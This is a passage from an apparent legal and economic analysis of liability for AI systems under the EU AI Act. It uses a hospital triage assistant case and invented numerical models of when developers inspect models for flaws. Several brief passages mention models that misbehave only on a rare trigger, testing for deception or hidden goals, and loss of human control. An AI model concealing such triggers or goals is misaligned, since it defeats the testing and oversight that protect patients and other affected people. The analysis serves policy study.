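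Two of the hospital's duties depend less on the vendor. The hospital controls how its nurses write notes, so it must ensure that those notes are suitable input for triage. It might have noticed a problem if it had compared them with the vendor's description of its test cases. It must also give the people who oversee the assistant the support they need. A nurse with a full waiting room and a few seconds for each ranking arguably lacks that support, even if she wouldn't have checked more carefully with more time. The hospital is therefore partly responsible for the conditions that could make her a moral crumple zone.

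### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these could easily happen by accident. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose chatbot for letters and meeting notes, and one department writes standing instructions telling the chatbot to rank emergency patients. The hospital is now the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the model's weights. Data Protection Report gives a similar example of an organisation creating an AI agent to sift job applications.

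A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its safety assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The Commission has yet to explain in detail how this works for AI. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, lists the guidelines the Commission plans to issue, including one set on substantial modification and another on responsibilities along the supply chain.

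Once the provider role has passed to someone else, the Act no longer treats the chatbot's maker as the provider of that system. Under product liability law, by contrast, original manufacturers can remain liable for defects they left in the product. The AI Act does require the original provider to help the new one. This year's amendments made that duty more specific, and it now includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", and giving targeted access for testing.

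The disclosure duty follows the actual-knowledge rule, so a company that has never tested how its chatbot judges urgency has no known failures to report. The access duty partly makes up for this by letting the new provider run tests itself. But the original provider owes neither duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of use may be enough to do this and leave the hospital without any help.

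That exception does not cover a company that supplies a model to the provider of a high-risk system, as the developer does in the triage case. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs to comply with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The amendments also introduced fines for breaching these duties of assistance, up to the usual €15 million or 3%.

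This gives the vendor a better bargaining position than the GDPR does. If it thought to, it could ask the developer to test the effect of note length or to provide enough access for the vendor to run the test itself.

### General-purpose models

The developer's duties come mainly from Article 53. It must document how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

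A vendor that gets too little information can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a dedicated channel for this, according to EUbusiness. The complaint would be strongest if the developer had withheld a test result, and weaker in the triage case, where the developer had no result to share because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all.

Developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can examine such a model, so a research laboratory has less need for written information, but this access hardly helps a hospital without specialists. The exemption also does not fit well with Article 25(4), which exempts other open-source components from its written-agreement requirement but not general-purpose models. The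 Act does not explain how a developer would make such an agreement with a company that simply downloads its weights.

Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example through cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Under Article 55, providers of either kind of model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and keep track of serious incidents.

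These demanding duties concern dangers to society at large, so a developer could meet them all without ever testing how its model ranks patients.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on patient records would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would not take on the model developer's duties, though it would still be the provider of the triage system it had built.

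The threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards or introduce a new fault. If the model is part of a high-risk system, that system's provider must test for such faults. For other uses, perhaps no one has a duty to document the altered model.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that do not follow it must demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

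The Code also addresses the split between control and knowledge within a company. A researcher who discovers a dangerous behaviour often cannot delay a release, and the executive who can may never hear of it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8 of the Code, which requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. Risk owners manage the risks, and others oversee how the company manages them. A support and monitoring function helps the risk owners and checks their work, while an assurance function examines whether the whole process is adequate.

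Companies must give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and access to information and knowledge. An executive at a company that follows the Code would find it harder to argue that nobody had passed on a warning, because the company should have arranged for warnings to be passed on. But access to the company's information is useful only if somebody has produced it. The European Commission also notes that the Code requires a healthy risk culture. A regulator would find this much harder to verify than a list of job titles.

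### Duties that begin with awareness

Several duties begin only when a company learns of a problem. A provider must report a serious incident, which includes serious harm to a person's health, as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the triage assistant is a medical device, the vendor would report the patient's injury under the separate medical device rules.

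After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This would matter in the triage case, where replacing the model with a newer version could make the fault impossible to reproduce.

A deadline that starts only when a company learns of an incident gives the company a reason to avoid finding out. Article 72 counters this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The vendor could not simply wait for complaints, and an authority could fine it for having no proper monitoring system even if the vendor knew of no incident.

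How much the vendor would learn depends on what it monitors. If it compared rankings with patients' final diagnoses, it would probably notice that the assistant ranked patients with short notes too low. If it counted only complaints, breakdowns and the rankings that nurses overrode, it would miss this patient, because her nurse agreed with the assistant. The Act requires monitoring in proportion to the risk but does not specify which of these plans to use. This year's amendments dropped a binding template for monitoring plans, and the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

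The vendor also depends on the hospital for most of the data. The hospital must report a serious incident to the vendor once it has identified one, but staff might blame a missed heart attack on a busy night and not suspect the AI system. Neither the hospital's reporting duty nor the vendor's requires them to tell the developer, and the developer has no monitoring duty under Article 72. The developer must keep track of serious incidents if its model poses systemic risk, but it has already deleted the request that led to this one.

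The monitoring duty makes it unlawful for a provider to ignore how its product performs, but a provider could meet the duty with a plan that is unlikely to reveal a fault.

### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if no other EU law already provides the same right.

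Article 86 could help the triage patient if the hospital avoided the GDPR's right by arguing that the nurse made the decision. It covers any decision that the deployer bases on the system's output, including one that a nurse confirms.

The hospital has to give the explanation because it controlled the decision, but it cannot see inside the model. The CJEU tried to avoid this mismatch in *SCHUFA*, whereas the AI Act allows it and sets a lower standard for the explanation. The hospital could truthfully tell the patient that the assistant suggested a low priority based on her symptoms and that a nurse agreed. It would not have to find out why the model reached that result, and the patient might never learn that the length of the note had affected it.

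### Does anyone have to look inside the model?

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary of the law, justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Yet none of the duties discussed here expressly requires interpretability research.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Because the article requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", a provider could probably comply by supplying good instructions, accuracy figures and warnings, though a strict reading could rule out models that nobody understands. Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools but doesn't require anyone to invent better ones.

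The Act's references to the state of the art could become more demanding after others have advanced the research. If interpretability methods became a standard part of testing for deception or hidden goals, a developer that left them out of its evaluations would struggle to show that it had met Article 55. The same change could strengthen a vendor's request for assistance under Article 25(4).

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems not only to document what they already know but also to test the systems, monitor them and investigate serious incidents. Those duties would be enough in the triage case. They would be less effective against a model that misbehaved only in response to a rare trigger, because a provider could test it thoroughly from outside and still miss the problem.

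If such a system later proves dangerous, Article 82 allows an authority to order the vendor or another responsible company to remove the risk, even if the system complies with the Act. This rule assigns responsibility almost entirely by control, but it applies only after the danger has become visible.

Authorities can also examine a high-risk system's documentation and training data themselves, and its source code if other checks have proved insufficient. A national authority that cannot get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models directly, and it can order companies to provide access and explanations for the systems it supervises. A developer that has never studied its model's internal workings could provide access but little explanation, so the AI Office would have to work out most of the explanation itself.

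## Which rule gives a single developer the strongest reason to look inside?

The AI Act does not expressly require anyone to do interpretability research, so the threat of liability may have to give companies a reason to do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to AI and argues that who bears the loss determines who invests in preventing it. But a company can only correct a flaw it has found, and looking for flaws costs money. Several economists have therefore modelled when liability leads a company to look for them.

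Their models compare strict liability with negligence. When one company makes all the decisions about a system, strict liability amounts to the control rule. Negligence can resemble either the should-have-known rule or the actual-knowledge rule, depending on what courts expect a careful company to know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that American product liability has drifted towards negligence for faults in design and warnings, so most American victims could not rely on a control rule as pure as the one in the models.

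### Paying to find out

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a company that does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out at a fixed cost, for instance through laboratory tests. He assumed that the company has no insurance, that courts make no mistakes, and that the company is risk neutral, meaning it cares about its average costs and not how much they vary. Under strict liability, the company does the right amount of testing. It pays for the tests, the precautions and the accidents, so minimising its own costs also minimises the total cost to society.

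Under negligence, the result depends on how the court defines reasonable care. Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, summarise which of Shavell's versions work:

| What the company must do to avoid liability | Does it test the right amount? |
|---|---|
| Test whenever testing is worth its cost, and take suitable care | Yes |
| Take the care that would suit a company that had tested whenever testing was worth its cost | Yes |
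| Take the care that suits what it actually knew | Not in general |
| Take the care that suits the true danger, even if finding out was not worth the cost | Not in general |

The version based on actual knowledge can reward ignorance. A company that has not tested only has to take the care that suits an average risk. One that has tested must take more care if the result is bad and may take less if it is good. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), a risk-neutral company gains from testing under this version only if the results lower its average spending on care. The company does not count the benefit to victims. The actual-knowledge rule is more lenient still, because a company owes nothing if it doesn't know about the risk.

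Negligence can also lead to too much investigation. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) considered companies that can buy advice about their liability before they act. If the advice is about liability that courts will determine correctly, companies buy the right amount under strict liability and too much under negligence. A company that meets the negligence standard doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so learning how to meet it can be worth more to the company than to society. If the advice is about mistakes that courts are likely to make, companies buy too much under either rule.

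### An invented example

In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of euros. A developer is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the flaw is present and not removed, it will cause harm of 100. Inspecting the model costs 4 and finds 75% of flaws, and repairing a flaw costs 10. The developer is risk neutral, uninsured and able to pay. The initial assumption is that victims can always prove a valid claim.

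Without inspection, the expected harm is 20% of 100, or 20. With inspection, the developer finds a flaw 15% of the time, so repairs cost 1.5 on average. In another 5% of cases the developer misses a flaw, which leaves an expected harm of 5.

| | Developer's expected cost without inspection | Developer's expected cost with inspection | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control rule** | 20 | 4 + 1.5 + 5 = 10.5 | Inspect |
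| **Actual-knowledge rule** | 0 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 | Do not inspect |
| **Should-have-known rule** | 15 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 | Inspect |

The developer inspects under the control rule because it faces the full cost to society. Under the actual-knowledge rule, it would pay 5.5 to learn about flaws for which it otherwise owes nothing, so it does not inspect, and the victims bear harm of 20.

Under the should-have-known rule, a developer that does not inspect is liable only for the flaws an inspection would have found, which cause expected harm of 15. A developer that inspects and repairs what it finds owes nothing more, so it has reason to inspect as long as courts usually catch developers that don't. If courts catch only a fraction *q* of them, skipping the inspection costs an expected 15*q*, and inspecting is worthwhile only if *q* is above 5.5/15, or about 37%.

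Courts may find that difficult. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and observe what the defendant did. In the example, the court would have to decide which flaws an inspection would have found in a model that nobody inspected.

Negligence can lead to wasteful inspection. Suppose the inspection in the same example costs 15 instead of 4, so that the total cost to society is 21.5 with it and 20 without it. If a court held any developer that had not inspected liable for all the harm, and excused every developer that had, the developer would still inspect, because it would pay 16.5 instead of 20. A court can prevent this by requiring only inspections that are worth their cost, or by excusing harm that no inspection would have prevented.

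### Better methods and safer training

At the original prices, the control rule and the should-have-known rule both lead the developer to inspect with existing methods. They differ in whether the developer would pay for better methods, which matters more for interpretability research.

Suppose that research could raise the share of flaws an inspection finds from 75% to 95%. Under the control rule, the developer's expected cost, excluding the cost of the research, would fall from 10.5 to 6.9. It would spend 0.4 more on repairs and pay 4 less for harm, so the research would be worth 3.6 to it. Under the should-have-known rule, its expected cost would rise from 5.5 to 5.9 even if the research were free, because it would have to repair flaws that it previously could not find and was not liable for.

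The result is different once somebody else has published the method. If courts then treat it as part of a reasonable inspection, a developer that keeps using the old method is liable for the additional flaws it misses. Its expected cost rises to 9.5, while adopting the new method costs only 5.9. The should-have-known rule therefore gives developers a good reason to adopt published methods but a weak reason to invent new ones.

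Alignment training raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer that already inspects its model could spend 2 on training that halves the chance of a flaw. Under the control rule, the training saves the developer 0.75 in repairs and 2.5 in harm, or 3.25 in total, so the developer pays for it. Under the should-have-known rule, the developer saves only the 0.75 in repairs, because victims already bear the harm from flaws that the inspection misses. It therefore skips the training, even though society would gain from it.

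A court could avoid this by treating the training itself as part of reasonable care. It would then need to know whether the training works, and the developer is likely to have the best evidence. Shavell's 2008 survey argues more generally that negligence fails to control any behaviour that courts would find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development.

The choice of rule also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Suppose the model is worth 8 before any of these costs. Its total cost to society is 10.5 even with an inspection, so releasing it does more harm than good. The developer would lose 2.5 by releasing it under the control rule, but would make a profit of 2.5 under the should-have-known rule.

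Uncertainty about the legal standard weakens this contrast. A developer that does not know what a court will consider reasonable may do more than the law requires, to reduce the risk of being wrongly found negligent. It might then pay for alignment training even under the should-have-known rule. But the same uncertainty could lead it to spend instead on whatever looks careful in court, such as extensive test reports.

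### When opacity is cheaper

We have assumed so far that victims can always prove their claims. In practice, most of the evidence is inside the company, and a company that never inspects its model produces less of it. This can cancel the incentive to inspect that the control rule would otherwise create.

Suppose that victims prove 20% of valid claims against a developer that never inspected its model, and 90% against one with inspection records. Without inspection, the developer expects to pay 20% of the expected harm of 20, or 4. With inspection, it pays 4 for the inspection, 1.5 for repairs and 90% of the remaining harm of 5, for a total of 10. Not inspecting therefore saves the developer 6 but raises the expected harm from 5 to 20.

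More generally, if victims win a share *p* of valid claims against an opaque developer and a share *r* against one with records, inspection pays when

20*p* > 5.5 + 5*r*.

With *r* at 90%, a developer no longer benefits from opacity once victims of an opaque developer win more than half the time. If inspection left no useful records, *p* and *r* would be equal and the threshold would be about 37%. Records raise the threshold because they help victims of flaws that the inspection missed.

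The should-have-known rule handles this problem better. If courts accept the records as proof of a reasonable inspection, the developer owes nothing for the flaws it missed. Inspection is then worth its cost if victims would win more than about 37% of their valid claims against a developer that did not inspect. At 45%, for example, the developer would inspect under this rule but not under the control rule.

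Records can also count against a careless developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's logs and risk assessments can show that it ignored signs of danger. The article considers this arguably worse than the conduct of a tugboat operator who failed to get the means of learning about a danger. That is a reasonable view of blame, but if courts punish only developers who have records, other developers will learn not to keep any.

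A standard remedy in economics is to raise damages. Shavell's survey explains that if an injurer is liable for harm with probability *q*, multiplying damages by 1/*q* restores the right incentive. An opaque developer that loses one in five valid cases against it would pay five times the harm, so its expected liability would return to 20. A developer with records, which loses nine in ten, would pay only slightly more than the harm. Its total expected cost would be 10.5, so it would be better off inspecting.

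This works only if the multiplier depends on how opaque the developer is. If a court multiplied everybody's damages by five, the opaque developer would expect to pay 20 and the developer with records 28. No uniform multiplier could make inspection financially worthwhile in this example, because the developer with records already has the higher expected liability, 4.5 compared with 4, before paying for the inspection or any repairs. Hamdani and Klement, who study collective punishment of professional firms, similarly conclude that harsh penalties on a firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

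A presumption may be easier to apply than a multiplier, because a court would not have to estimate how often victims' claims fail. If courts presumed a defect whenever a defendant could not explain its model's behaviour, and victims then won 60% of their claims against opaque developers, staying opaque would cost a developer 12 and inspecting its model would cost 10. The new European presumptions could have this effect, provided they cover developers that never created evidence as well as those that refuse to hand it over.

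### Giving up access

An access rule is supposed to make those who can inspect a model do so. If the developer in the example cannot give up its access, it is liable for all the harm, just as under the control rule, so it inspects and expects to pay 10.5. But a company without access would pay nothing, so any company that could give up its access for less than 10.5 would have a reason to give it up.

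A developer that trains and hosts a model cannot realistically give up the weights, but much of its other access is optional. It could delete its customers' requests, store no activations and ask not to receive error reports. A vendor could decline the technical access that the AI Act entitles it to request. A hospital might choose a closed model over an open-weight one solely because it could examine the open one. If the threshold for liability depended on expertise, a company might even avoid hiring interpretability researchers.

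A company can give up access to records more easily than control of its product, because a company that no longer decides how its product works has little left to sell. Once the records are gone, investigators and victims cannot use them either, so an access rule could leave everybody with less information than they would have without it.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep records, as the AI Act does for some logs, or by treating a company as having any access it could reasonably have obtained. The second change would make the rule similar to the should-have-known rule, because a court would have to decide what access a reasonable company would have sought. A narrower access rule that covered only the weights would avoid most of these effects, but for companies that host their own models it would largely duplicate the control rule.

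### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Regulators often require companies to publish what they know about a product's dangers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* how this can leave companies knowing less. In their model, each company makes a different product and does not know how harmful it is. It can find out at a cost that varies between companies, and can prove the result to customers. Customers know the range of possible harm but cannot tell which companies have tested. The government can enforce a duty to disclose but does not regulate how much companies test.

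Suppose first that companies are not liable for harm and disclosure is voluntary. A company that tests its model will publish a good result to increase sales and withhold a bad one. Silence makes customers suspicious, but only up to a point, because they can't tell whether a silent company got a bad result or never tested.

Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests its product and gets a bad result has to publish it and lose sales. Untested companies are also better off than under voluntary disclosure, because customers assume a silent company doesn't know the risks and no longer suspect it of hiding them. Both effects make testing less attractive, so fewer companies do it. Either regime can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure lets customers avoid products that companies know to be dangerous, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and therefore more published good results.

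Negligence does not change this outcome. In the model, companies take the care that the law requires, so they are never liable and customers still bear the harm. Strict liability removes the difference between the two regimes. Customers always receive full compensation, so they do not need to know the risk, and a company loses no sales by publishing a bad result. It still has a reason to test, because it must estimate its liability to set the right price. If customers can also protect themselves, strict liability gives the company a reason to publish even bad results, because it pays for accidents and well-informed customers have fewer of them.

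This suggests that the AI Act's duty to share known limitations would encourage more testing if combined with a control rule. However, Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company chooses its safety precautions before it learns about the harm, so it uses test results to set prices and inform customers but never to repair the product. An AI developer can often fix a flaw it finds, so under any rule that would hold it liable for that flaw, testing is more valuable than in their model.

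They also note that mandatory disclosure would have no such drawback if the government could perfectly regulate testing. Actual rules are much cruder. American regulations, for example, required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems choose their own measures and thresholds, so a provider worried about what it might have to disclose could choose tests that are unlikely to find anything.

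### Insurance and bad news

Liability insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular premium, and its effect on inspection depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the developer is fully insured under the control rule and the premium reflects the risk. Without an inspection, the premium is 20. After a clean inspection, the chance of a hidden flaw is about 6%, so the premium falls to about 6 and the developer still has a reason to inspect. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the developer would pay for inspections and repairs and get nothing back.

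Shavell's survey explains that when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, they typically sell only partial cover, so customers bear some of the loss. In the example, if the premium did not depend on whether the developer inspected, the developer would have to bear at least about 37% of any loss for inspecting to be worthwhile.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle identify a less obvious problem that arises even when insurers can observe everything. They assume that companies are risk averse, meaning they will pay to avoid uncertainty, that insurance is fairly priced, and that information is free and perfect. A company does not know whether an accident would do a little damage or a lot. Finding out helps it choose the right precautions but is also a gamble, because bad news means a higher premium and more spending on safety. A company that stays ignorant can insure at the average price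 and avoid the gamble.

Without insurance, strict liability always gives companies in this model a reason to find out. With insurance, a company prefers ignorance if its dislike of the gamble outweighs the expected savings. Under strict liability, the company's choice is also the best one for society in the model, because victims are fully compensated either way and the company bears the cost of the uncertainty. That conclusion depends on full compensation, and money may not fully compensate the triage patient for permanent heart damage.

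In the invented example, whether the gamble of inspecting deters a developer depends on the cost of repairs. If a repair costs 10, the developer pays about 10 in total after a clean inspection and 14 if the inspection finds a flaw. Both are below the premium of 20 for an uninspected model, so even a very cautious developer would inspect. If the repair required retraining and cost 60, the developer would still pay about 10 after a clean inspection but 64 after a bad one. Its average cost would be 18, only 2 less than the premium for an uninspected model, and a cautious developer might well prefer the certain 20. Cheaper repairs would therefore encourage developers to look for flaws.

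An insurer could also solve the problem by paying for repairs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy that charges every company the same premium and gives a rebate to those that investigate, find a serious danger and take the precautions it requires. In the example with expensive repairs, a policy covering both repairs and harm would cost 14. Including the inspection, the developer would pay 18 whatever it found, so it would have no reason to prefer ignorance.

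Research suggests that insurance greatly weakens the financial threat of a lawsuit. One study found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had paid from their own pockets. But most liability policies come up for renewal each year, and an insurer can then charge a policyholder with a bad record more.

AI companies may have the opposite problem, a lack of insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. A developer without insurance bears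 its own losses, so it cannot pay for certainty about its costs while remaining ignorant of its model's flaws. But it also has no insurer to offer it a lower premium for inspecting the model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help build a robust American market for AI insurance. Such a market would encourage inspection only if premiums depended on what developers did to find flaws.

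### Reputation, competition and learning from use

The example leaves out the customers' reaction. If the developer would lose more than about 37 in business when a flaw came to light, it would inspect even under the actual-knowledge rule. Shavell's survey notes that customers with perfect knowledge of a product's risks would pay less for dangerous products, which would give companies the right incentives without any liability. But hospitals cannot judge a model's risks very well. Reputation also protects customers better than it protects strangers, such as the owner of a computer system that an AI agent breaks into.

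A developer that could not afford to pay 100 would have less to lose than the example assumes, and so less reason to inspect. Competition can also weaken the incentive, because an inspection may delay a release while a rival takes the market. Under both the control rule and the should-have-known rule, the inspection is worth 13.5 to the developer, so it would inspect if the delay cost it less than 9.5 on top of the price of the inspection. Otherwise, it would release the model without inspecting it.

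Competition can also keep worthwhile research from being funded. A new interpretability method is worth 3.6 to each developer under the control rule, so it would save five developers in the same position 18 in total. If the research cost 10, it would be worth doing, but no single developer would pay for it unless it could charge the others. The control rule makes a developer pay for the harm its own model does, but does not reward it for helping its rivals prevent harm. Public funding or a joint laboratory might be needed alongside the rule.

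Another omission is who can best bear the uncertainty. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) finds that strict liability is better when harms occur independently and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the injurer does, while negligence is better when harms are correlated and there are many victims. A flaw in a widely used model fits the second case because every copy has it and it can harm thousands of people at once. This is a serious argument against the control rule, but it concerns who should carry the risk, not who will look for the flaw.

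Finally, the example assumes that an inspection before release can find most flaws. Goeschl and Pfrommer study the opposite case, where more laboratory testing would not help and people learn whether a technology is dangerous only if enough of them use it. They cite a 1998 study claiming that more than half of the drugs approved in the United States turned out to have serious side effects that trials had missed. In their model, strict liability makes each user pay for any harm, but each user gets only part of the benefit of what they learn because the information becomes public. If the technology looks too risky to be worth using for its own sake, nobody tries it or finds out whether it is safe.

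A well-designed negligence rule can then do better when the stakes are high, because it lets the people who would benefit most use the technology and sets a standard of care that deters the rest. The same reasoning could support some protection for careful developers whose models have dangers that appear only in real-world use. That reasoning would not apply to the triage assistant, because a simple trial would have exposed its fault. As interpretability methods reveal more before release, fewer dangers will remain that appear only in use.

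## What changes when provider and deployer can each prevent the harm?

Under the control rule, a single developer that makes every decision and pays for all the harm has a strong reason to inspect its model. The rule does not settle who should pay when two companies each control part of a system. In the triage case, the vendor could have made the assistant more accurate, and the hospital could have checked its rankings more carefully. The hospital can't fully tell how much the vendor spent on accuracy, and the vendor can't fully tell how closely a nurse looks at each ranking.

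Splitting liability between provider and deployer gives each less incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the vendor of a hospital's AI assistant could prevent €100,000 of expected harm by spending €60,000 on better training data. If it were liable for all the harm, it would spend the money. But if it split liability equally with the hospital, the spending would save it only €50,000, so it would leave the assistant as it was. Splitting liability also reduces the hospital's incentive to give nurses time for checking.

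### Checking and hidden accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares making the developer liable with making the "operator" liable, meaning the professional who uses the AI. The operator chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is worth more to the operator but may seriously harm someone else. One example in the paper's 2026 revision is a physician choosing between an established medicine and surgery.

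The AI recommends one of the options. Its accuracy, in this model, is the probability that the recommendation rests on sound information. A recommendation that does is always correct. Any other is a hallucination, a confident answer without a sound basis, and is correct half the time. The operator can pay to check the recommendation. Checking never raises a false alarm but misses some hallucinations. The developer can secretly pay to raise accuracy above a baseline that everyone knows.

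An operator who is liable for the harm faces all the costs and benefits of checking, so it checks exactly when doing so is worthwhile for society. If the AI is inaccurate, the operator avoids the risky option whatever the AI recommends. If the AI is more accurate, the operator checks its recommendations, and if it is very accurate, the operator follows them without checking. If the developer is liable instead, an operator with little reputation to lose follows every favourable recommendation without checking.

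Operator liability gives the developer no reason to make improvements that customers can't see. Customers pay for the accuracy they expect, and an improvement they can't see doesn't change their expectations, so a developer that owes nothing for harm stays at the baseline. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest even if no customer notices.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with numbers. The risky option is worth 4 to the operator, and in 30% of cases it is dangerous and would cause harm of 20, plus a loss of 4 to the operator's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Solving their example for two baselines gives these results, where the joint gain is what the two parties earn together after compensating victims:

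| Baseline accuracy | Who is liable | Final accuracy | Operator checks? | Chance of harm | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Operator | 0.50 | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | Developer | 0.63 | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | Operator | 0.80 | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 0.80 | Developer | 0.89 | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

Operator liability is better at the lower baseline, where checking is worth more than the extra accuracy. Developer liability becomes better once the baseline passes about 0.65. Above about 0.89, nobody would check under either rule, so operator liability would have no advantage. The best allocation can therefore shift to the developer as models improve.

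However, developer liability, though the better rule here, makes harm nearly three times as likely at a baseline of 0.80. Much of the gain comes from risky choices that would have turned out well but that an operator who checked would have abandoned after finding a hallucination. This gain justifies the added harm only if money can fully compensate the victims.

Better checking by operators can also lead a liable developer to invest too little in accuracy, because the developer expects to pay for fewer accidents when operators catch more hallucinations. Operators may also check less than the model predicts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that each deployer pays for its own checking, while much of the benefit, such as better tools and shared safety knowledge, goes to others.

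The trade-off disappears if customers can observe accuracy. The developer can then charge for an improvement, and operator liability alone gives both parties the right incentives. Reliable outside testing or interpretability could therefore partly replace developer liability. But an average score would not have been enough in the triage case, because the hospital needed to know how the assistant performed on short notes.

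### Paying only if the operator checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the operator checked the AI's output, and the operator pays otherwise. This gives the operator a stronger reason to check, and at intermediate levels of accuracy it can also lead the developer to invest. But when the model is very accurate, operators don't find checking worthwhile, so the developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve the model further.

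The rule also requires a court to establish that the operator checked and, in some cases, what the operator found. Otherwise, an operator with little reputation at stake could check, discover a hallucination, go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay. With the numbers above, such an operator would check models with an accuracy of up to about 0.95, but only to shift liability. In the triage case, the logs would show that the nurse confirmed the ranking, but not whether she had reconsidered the patient's symptoms.

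*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor and finds that the best liability rule depends on what a court can distinguish from the medical record. Developers can design that record as well as the medical advice. Under the conditional rule, a vendor would want the log to show how few seconds a nurse spent on each ranking, since this could prove that she had not really checked. A hospital would prefer a product that recorded only her confirmation.

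### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) ask how a doctor's liability changes when a diagnostic system can explain its diagnoses. They compare an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which justifies its conclusions as a human colleague would.

A doctor who rejects the Oracle's diagnosis is fully liable if the Oracle was right. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis can point out that the system made the same mistake, and may share the liability with the manufacturer or escape it. Let *p* be the probability that the Oracle is right, *L* the full liability and *s* the doctor's share after accepting a wrong diagnosis. Agreeing costs the doctor (1 − *p*)*sL* on average, and disagreeing costs *pL*. Agreeing is therefore cheaper whenever

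*p* > *s*/(1 + *s*).

If the doctor would bear half the liability, they can lower their expected liability by agreeing with any system that is right more than a third of the time. Regulators are unlikely to approve such a poor system, but better systems create the same incentive. Wei and colleagues call this a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them from lawsuits over what is best for the patient.

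The calculation leaves out what the doctor already knows. A doctor who is almost certain from a heart tracing that the patient is having a heart attack would be foolish to accept an Oracle's low ranking. The incentive to agree is strongest when the doctor is unsure, which is also when an independent opinion would be most useful.

With the AI Colleague, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis is fully liable, because the explanation should have revealed the error. A doctor who rejects a correct one is fully liable too. The doctor can either agree every time or assess each diagnosis independently. Wei and colleagues give diligence *k* and explainability *E* values up to 1, and assume that

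chance of catching an error = *k* × *p* × *E*

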